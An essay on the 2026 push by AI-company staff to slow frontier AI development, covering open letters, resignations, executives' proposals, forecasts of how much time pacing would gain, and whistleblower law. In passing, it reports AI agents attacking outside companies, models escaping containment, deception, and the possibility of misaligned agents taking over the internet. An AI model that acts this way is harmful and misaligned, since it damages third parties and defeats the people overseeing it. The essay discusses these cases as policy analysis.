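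The condition about money is the furthest from being met. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026, nearly ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, and many of the people who would have to support a slowdown own shares. A pause that bound every company would cost each one less than pausing alone, but it could still reduce the value of the whole industry.

Practitioners have the most control over what they ask for. Amodei proposes that a company wait a short time before using a new model to help build the next one. His request is narrower than the 2023 letter's and closer to the one Berg and his colleagues made. But a biologist knows when she is putting a toxin gene into a bacterium, while an engineer who uses AI to write code all day may find it much harder to say when that work counts as helping to build the next model.

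## The 2026 appeals from inside AI companies and what followed

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people at frontier AI companies began publicly asking for ways to slow their own field. Their first joint appeal came on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and another company.

### The July statement

The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control it. It said that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

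The people at AI companies who made the 2026 appeals asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They were concerned with AI that builds AI rather than AI in general. They did not specify the tools, which might include technical ones, such as a way to check how much computing power a company uses for automated research, and governance ones, such as a treaty.

Some headlines made the statement sound stronger than it was. The headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a request for help with "an AI slowdown plan", but according to the article, the tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, said plainly that the statement was not a call to stop.

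A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of whom, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The number reached 1,171 in late July and 1,324 by early August, when Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recorded it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

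Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, several of the 2026 signatories could have delayed a training run themselves, but their statement did not commit them to postponing anything. In this respect, they asked less of themselves than Paul Berg and his fellow biologists did in 1974.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was therefore partly a message from companies to the government, which makes it weaker evidence that staff were pressuring their employers.

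### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

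Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify going on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his view as that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it. His resignation is therefore evidence of how an insider judged the incentives, but it does not show that either company had done something outsiders didn't know about.

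Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff must stay six months before their first shares vest. He still held shares in OpenAI, and his criticism could only have hurt their value.

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time, unusually, colleagues who were staying agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

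These statements are better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than of how large the danger is. Others in the field have held similar beliefs for years. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

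Coxon had also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Hubinger and Marks accepted much of his description but stayed in their jobs.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that more capable agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

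Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would admit them. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
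3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Under Amodei's proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

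The other companies' leaders replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct that evening. Altman went further by agreeing to give evaluators employee-like access, and he said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

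They gave up little by agreeing in principle, just as Musk had given up little by signing the 2023 letter. Altman's promise was more specific, so outsiders can check whether he keeps it. He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards 2027.

### The Security Council and the October letter

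On September 23, at a meeting France convened, Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI could threaten humanity. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of his country's 2027 G20 presidency.

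The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, gave the appeals less encouragement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed both a pause and new structures of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called on countries to promote open-source models. Promoting them would make it harder to control the pace of AI development, because a developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published.

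Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council not to accept the companies' claim that they cannot slow down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to the text of *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. But he advised governments not to count on the companies doing so. He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy, and proposed licences and compulsory liability insurance.

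On October 13, five days after Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined more than 400 scientists in signing an open letter about containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted an international body to standardise containment and keep a record of failures. Companies would have to report every failure, and the public would eventually learn of it.

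This body would set standards and collect reports, but the signatories did not ask for it to license models or stop their release, so calling it a "regulator" overstates its powers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a stronger body, a "technology stability board" that would also regulate the testing and release of models.

### What staff action caused

The reasons that the people involved gave suggest that these events were not a chain in which each caused the next, although several happened in quick succession.

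| Development | Reason given at the time | Probable effect of staff action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, summer | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | Small |
| Hubinger's and Marks's public warnings, September | Coxon's post | Direct |
| Amodei's essay, September 12 | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Its vocabulary, possibly its timing |
| Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 12 | Amodei's essay | Indirect |
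| Security Council session, September 23 | Fear of losing control of AI | Not visible |
| Scientists' letter, October 13 | Containment failures | Not visible |

Coxon's clearest achievement was publicity. His post had over 115 million views within about a day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited his resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. By that weekend, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. They had other reasons to be seen acting, since an election was 51 days away, but Coxon's post probably helped make AI an urgent subject.

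But politicians had begun to act before he resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a ban on superintelligence. In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The attack contributed more to the training pauses than the July statement did. By July 30, two days after the statement appeared, Altman had said that the attack forced OpenAI to pause. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to growing concern, including the staff statement, so staff may have somewhat influenced what the companies did later in the summer. Any such influence was brief. On August 28, one month after its chief scientist signed the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any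 it had released.

Amodei's essay is harder to assess. He named it after the July statement, which he linked to, but did not list Coxon's resignation among his reasons. That omission is weak evidence, because a chief executive has an obvious motive not to credit an employee who has just accused the company of irresponsibility. The earlier record is more informative, since Anthropic had already proposed in June "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, modeled loosely on nuclear arms control, according to Scientific American. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published similar plans for regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said then that everyone at the frontier agreed on third-party testing.

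Amodei would therefore probably have called for pacing in 2026 even if Coxon had stayed. The resignation may have brought the essay forward by days or weeks and made rivals more willing to agree with it publicly. But staff could have influenced their leaders earlier, in meetings and private messages that outsiders cannot see. If records of those exchanges become public, they could show that employees had more influence than described here.

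If Marks is right that senior people worry most, staff did not need to persuade them of the danger. Uncertainty about what others would do held the leaders back, and a public statement can reduce it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. People have common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the earlier two-company example, the altruistic company should delay if it thinks its rival is at least 16% likely to do the same. A statement signed by the rival's scientists could raise the altruistic company's estimate above 16% without changing anyone's views on AI.

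Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, the staff behind these appeals did not threaten to leave together. The appeals made the subject harder for executives and politicians to avoid, but executives still decided what each company would give up.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules. Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, and that Anthropic could revise any that became inconvenient. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

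Karpf's most concrete criticism is of embedded evaluators, who Karpf argues cannot be effective without the legal backing that bank supervisors have. Karpf also sees a problem with their pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from the company's own investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

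Part of this criticism is mistaken. Amodei's essay calls on governments to make evaluators compulsory, whereas Karpf writes that he wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In November Amodei proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test frontier models, and that the government could block a release, or even a training run inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

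Evaluators gain no independence from a proposed law until legislators pass it, and even then Karpf's point about pay would apply unless the law also funded the evaluators' work. A levy on all frontier companies, paid to a public body that hired the evaluators, would deal with much of the problem. Karpf also notes that the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers more aggressively, so the government need not wait for Amodei's proposals or anyone else's.

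The companies do not seem to be steering Congress together. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic by December. The leaders who praised the September essay had agreed to a general direction, but a draft law would commit them to much more.

### How much time pacing would gain

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei's plans are far too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to the November essay, which proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models in AI research. Lifland and colleagues used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of this wait, generously assuming that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

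| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. By the same method, a six-week delay to one training run, such as the one Anthropic announced in November, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

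Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to be highly confident of aligning a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

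Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but Lifland's estimates suggest the waiting period would add only a few months. Amodei also accepted that democracies would fall behind China if they slowed down by more than their lead. His other measures would therefore have to provide most of the extra time, or the lead would have to grow. This helps explain why he supports both talks with China and strict controls on exports to it. The controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to talk.

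### China and the cost of delay

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that if American companies slow down, less scrupulous adversaries will catch up. After the September essay, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Sacks and Bengio disagree about almost everything else in this debate, but both think companies can slow down on their own. Anthropic has since met part of the challenge by admitting evaluators and delaying a training run.

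The rivalry argument is strongest against a long pause by one country, which few of Sacks's main opponents want. Amodei would limit pacing to the length of the American lead, and even Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed. They disagree with Sacks mainly about whether China might agree to anything. The American and Chinese governments made some progress in September, when they began a dialogue on AI and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on research, since neither side has to give anything up.

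Sacks had also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation is a good example, though no one in aviation was then racing a hostile state to build a decisive new kind of aircraft.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different objection, though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. According to Semafor, he thinks superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". A pacing agreement could have that effect if it froze the current order of companies or made it illegal for newcomers to catch up. But an unpaced race could also end with one winner, especially if self-improving AI lets the leader pull away. At the Security Council, Amodei and Altman both called for the world to prevent one company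 or country from concentrating the power of AI.

Kratsios appealed to AI's benefits at the Security Council, saying that the United States wanted its partners to share in them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, also takes this argument seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any delay will lead to some deaths.

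A hypothetical example shows how large the danger must be to justify a delay. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would then save lives overall if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. Hubinger puts that chance above 10%, so by his estimate the extra year would need to remove only about an eightieth of the danger. Someone who puts it at 0.01% would oppose the delay even if it removed the danger completely.

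The example assumes that everyone slows down. If a less careful developer took the lead during that year, the delay could both increase the chance of catastrophe and lead to the 10 million deaths. Amodei proposes keeping the delay short enough to prevent this, and he expects progress "will still seem fast" to the people waiting for its benefits.

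## What an AI practitioner owes

The practitioners who asked governments in 2026 for ways to slow AI did not say what they should do themselves in the meantime. Older professions have written rules for people whose employer endangers the public.

### Professional codes

In the United States, state boards license the engineers who approve designs for bridges and buildings. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and the boards enforce similar rules. If a superior overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers responsible for the design.

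Members of IEEE, an international body for electrical and computer engineers, also promise in their code to hold public safety paramount and to disclose dangers promptly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, added a passage on machine learning to its code in 2018, requiring members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often or not deploy it. A member who sees signs of danger must report them, and may need to blow the whistle if managers do nothing, although the code also warns that careless reports can do harm.

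These codes have little influence on AI staff, because nobody needs a licence or an ACM membership to train a frontier model. ACM can at most expel a member who breaks its code, which would hardly affect a machine learning engineer's career. In 1999 ACM opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it six years later, after only 81 people had taken it.

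Even people who know the ACM code may not use it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 168 students and professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers.

A licence would strengthen the position of an engineer who wanted to refuse an order, because any licensed replacement who accepted it would risk the same penalty. But a disciplinary board needs an agreed standard of competent work. Structural engineers have well-tested ways to calculate whether a bridge will stand, while nobody has an equivalent for superintelligent systems. A board could still punish clearer faults, such as hiding a bad test result.

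### Where the duties come from

Practitioners can have duties that no professional body enforces, and the most obvious is not to cause harm. An engineer who releases a chatbot knowing that it gives children dangerous advice is at fault in much the same way as a structural engineer who approves a weak beam. The duty is harder to apply to frontier models, because hundreds of people build each one and the worst harm might come only after a criminal misuses it or it does something nobody intended.

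Some of these cases are complicity, which means participating in a wrong that other people commit. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. He argues that each crew member was still accountable for what they all did together, because each had intentionally joined in.

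By this reasoning, an engineer cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the size of the team. But engineers can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. People who believe that a careful company makes AI safer overall will deny that it is, while critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo think that scaling up AI is itself wrong. Lepora and Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity comes in degrees, which depend partly on how bad the wrong is, how much the person knew and how essential the contribution was. Someone who designs a training method is more deeply involved than someone who maintains payroll software.

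People who have done nothing wrong may still have a duty to help. *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book by Simon, Powers and Gunnemann about what universities should do with their shares, gives four conditions for such a duty: someone is in serious need, a bystander knows about it, the bystander is able to help, and nobody else is likely to. They called this the Kew Gardens principle, after the New York neighbourhood where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. The press reported that 38 neighbours did nothing, though those reports later proved exaggerated.

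Frontier AI staff often meet the knowledge and ability conditions. They see test results that never reach outsiders, and some have skills their employer would struggle to replace. Whether anyone else is likely to help depends largely on the law. If government inspectors saw the same results and could stop a release, the public would depend much less on an engineer's willingness to speak. A practitioner's duty to step in is therefore greatest while regulation lags, and should shrink as legal safeguards arrive.

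### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A laboratory offers George a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic about it will take the job. A person who judged actions only by their results would probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh.

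The effect of one person's refusal to do certain work can depend heavily on how many others refuse. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers working to make its models more capable. If one refuses, the company hires a replacement who is 90% as productive, so it loses a tenth of one researcher's work. If 200 refuse, the company has to hire less suitable people, who are on average only 70% as productive. It then loses the work of 60 researchers (200 × 0.3), rather than the 20 it would lose if the replacements were 90% as productive.

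The table assumes that each new replacement is slightly less productive than the one before.

| Number who refuse | Total work lost, in posts | Loss from the last person to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.5 |

The 200th refusal costs the company five times as much as the first. Researchers who each decide alone may correctly conclude that their own refusal would achieve almost nothing, yet overlook most of what they could achieve together. One remedy is a conditional pledge, in which people promise to refuse a task only if a certain number of colleagues do the same. If too few join, no one has to refuse, so signing carries little risk. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover a protest purely about public safety.

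Even joint refusal has limits. Sixty posts are only 6% of the company's research staff. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's research would take about three weeks longer, or less if AI did some of the missing work. If 60 of the 200 took new, equally productive posts at rival companies, the rivals would gain as much work as the company lost. The example also leaves out how cautious the researchers are. If the 200 were the company's most cautious, their replacements might do less work but also check it less carefully.

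The example is about effects, and blame does not always depend on effects. A hired killer is guilty of murder even if the client had another killer ready. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, but that does not show he should have stayed.

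If the work is wrong, the researchers who continue may therefore share the blame for what 200 of them could have prevented. But we can't tell from the example how large each share is. We might blame each person for the tenth of a post they could have withheld alone, or for an equal share of the 60 posts, which is three-tenths of a post. It would also be unfair to blame someone who offered to join a refusal as much as someone who talked colleagues out of one. No calculation of this kind can establish whether the work was wrong.

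### The case against putting the burden on staff

Many people think that elected governments, not engineers, should set the pace of AI. The staff of frontier companies are few, highly paid and not accountable to voters, and they may be wrong about the dangers or about what risks the public would accept. Schiff (2026), a US senator from California, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake.

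Congress now has proposals that would give the government this role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published in draft in early December. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies' models improve, and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If capabilities doubled every four months, as McGuire's sources found, models would by then be about 23 times as capable.

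Respect for elected governments is a much stronger reason against some actions than others. An engineer who secretly sabotaged a training run would impose their own judgement on everyone. But an engineer who gives evidence to legislators helps them decide, and one who openly refuses a task leaves the company and the government free to act.

Others argue that the lives AI could save create a duty to build it. But most people think the duty to help is weaker than the duty not to harm. A drug company isn't allowed to skip trials because its drug might save lives. Replaceability also applies to benefits. A researcher who says their capability work does no harm because someone else would do it can't claim full credit for any cures that work leads to.

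It may also be unfair to hold ordinary staff responsible for a market. In the two-company example, even a company lost by delaying alone, and an employee has far less choice than a company. Some employees' visas depend on their jobs.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a way to accept much of this objection without excusing everyone. Writing about sweatshops, she argued that people who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to change it, even if they don't deserve blame for it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they gain from the system, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. By these standards, a researcher with scarce skills and valuable shares should do a good deal, and much more than a contractor who labels data for an hourly wage.

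### When to warn outsiders

The philosopher Richard De George wrote the best-known account of when employees should report their employer to outsiders. He developed it around 1980 while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thought that going public was permissible if the first three of these conditions held, and obligatory if all five did:

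1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried every other route inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

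De George wanted to protect companies from careless accusations and employees from a duty to become martyrs. His critics reply that his conditions are too strict, because an employee who tries every internal route may run out of time. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, warned managers that seals in the rockets could fail. The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. By the time managers overruled them, they had only hours left to persuade anyone else. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

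Michael Davis pointed out in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that Boisjoly became famous for testimony he gave after the disaster, too late to prevent it. If the duty to blow the whistle rests on preventing harm, it is hard to explain why he should have testified. Davis instead bases the duty on complicity, so employees must reveal what they know if their work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing.

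De George's conditions fit some AI dangers badly. A companion chatbot that harms a child leaves a transcript, but evidence that a future model might escape control consists mostly of test results that experts interpret differently. De George makes warning a duty only when the evidence is convincing, so a warning about such a model would be optional however terrible the danger. A lower standard of proof seems reasonable if the possible harm is bad enough, at least for a confidential report to a regulator, which does less damage than a public accusation if it is wrong.

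Confidentiality can also serve safety, as Anthropic argued when it withheld evidence from the public. A practitioner should therefore reveal only what is necessary, and only to people who can act on it. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic was easier to justify in this respect, because he could criticise the companies' incentives without disclosing a secret.

People who are unsure whether a danger is real can ask for advice first. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service that lets people inside AI companies anonymously submit questions that contain no confidential information. A panel of experts then helps them judge whether there is a problem. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which runs the service.

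### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. OpenAI released former staff from such promises and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

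In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

They asked companies to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, and to let staff discuss those risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Companies could reasonably worry about who would decide that those routes had failed.

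Unfair dismissals are harder to address than contract clauses, which a company can delete, because someone has to prove that the dismissal was unfair. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The outcome of such cases depends heavily on which side the law requires to prove its account.

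### Legal protection at the end of 2026

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | Violations of the law; for some staff, catastrophic risks |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Explicitly covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
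| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and some serious dangers |

In California, any employee can report that a company has broken SB 53, for example by lying about its safety measures or ignoring its own safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this as a real advance, because it lets staff tell the authorities when a company's public statements are false. But only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents have protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. This group could include a large part of the staff or only a small safety team, and courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments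 narrowed the group.

The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the state, SB 53 would have protected them only if they reasonably expected harm on this scale or had also found a violation of the law.

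Employees who qualify have strong rights in court. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, an employee need only show that a report contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company may not use a contract to prevent a protected report. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform directors every quarter.

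However, LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages. SB 53 does not protect contractors, outside evaluators or people who go to the press. California's attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger doesn't involve breaking the law.

New York's general labour law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects them when they report a serious danger to the public, even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

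European law gives people more choice over where to report. Koivula and Koch explain that employees may go to the authorities without first using an internal channel. They may go public if nobody has acted properly on a report within three months (six in exceptional cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The employer must prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report. But the directive protects only people whose work relationship falls under EU law, which excludes most staff in San Francisco. It also may not cover risks from models that a company uses only internally.

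The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send reports and documents to the AI Office anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office aims to say within three months what it has done about a report. National governments have been slow to make the EU's whistleblower directive work, and Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* attributes most of the directive's weaknesses to them.

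Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Until December 2027, an engineer who reports that a hiring system fails to meet those rules may be unable to cite a breach of the Act, although data protection or discrimination law might apply.

The American bill would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, it would also protect reports to members of Congress, regulators and managers, and stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties.

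The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no action in the 13 months after the Senate sent the bill to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

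Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company "failed to appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It does not clearly compensate whistleblowers for lost shares or stop an employer from threatening their visas. It also does not protect disclosures to the public or outside evaluators who report a company they don't work for. METR's team inside Anthropic could therefore lack protection under both this bill and SB 53.

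Anthropic's staff may have gained some federal protection when the company went public in November. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders or violations of securities rules. An employee who reported that Anthropic had misled investors about a safety test might be protected even if the test revealed no catastrophic risk.

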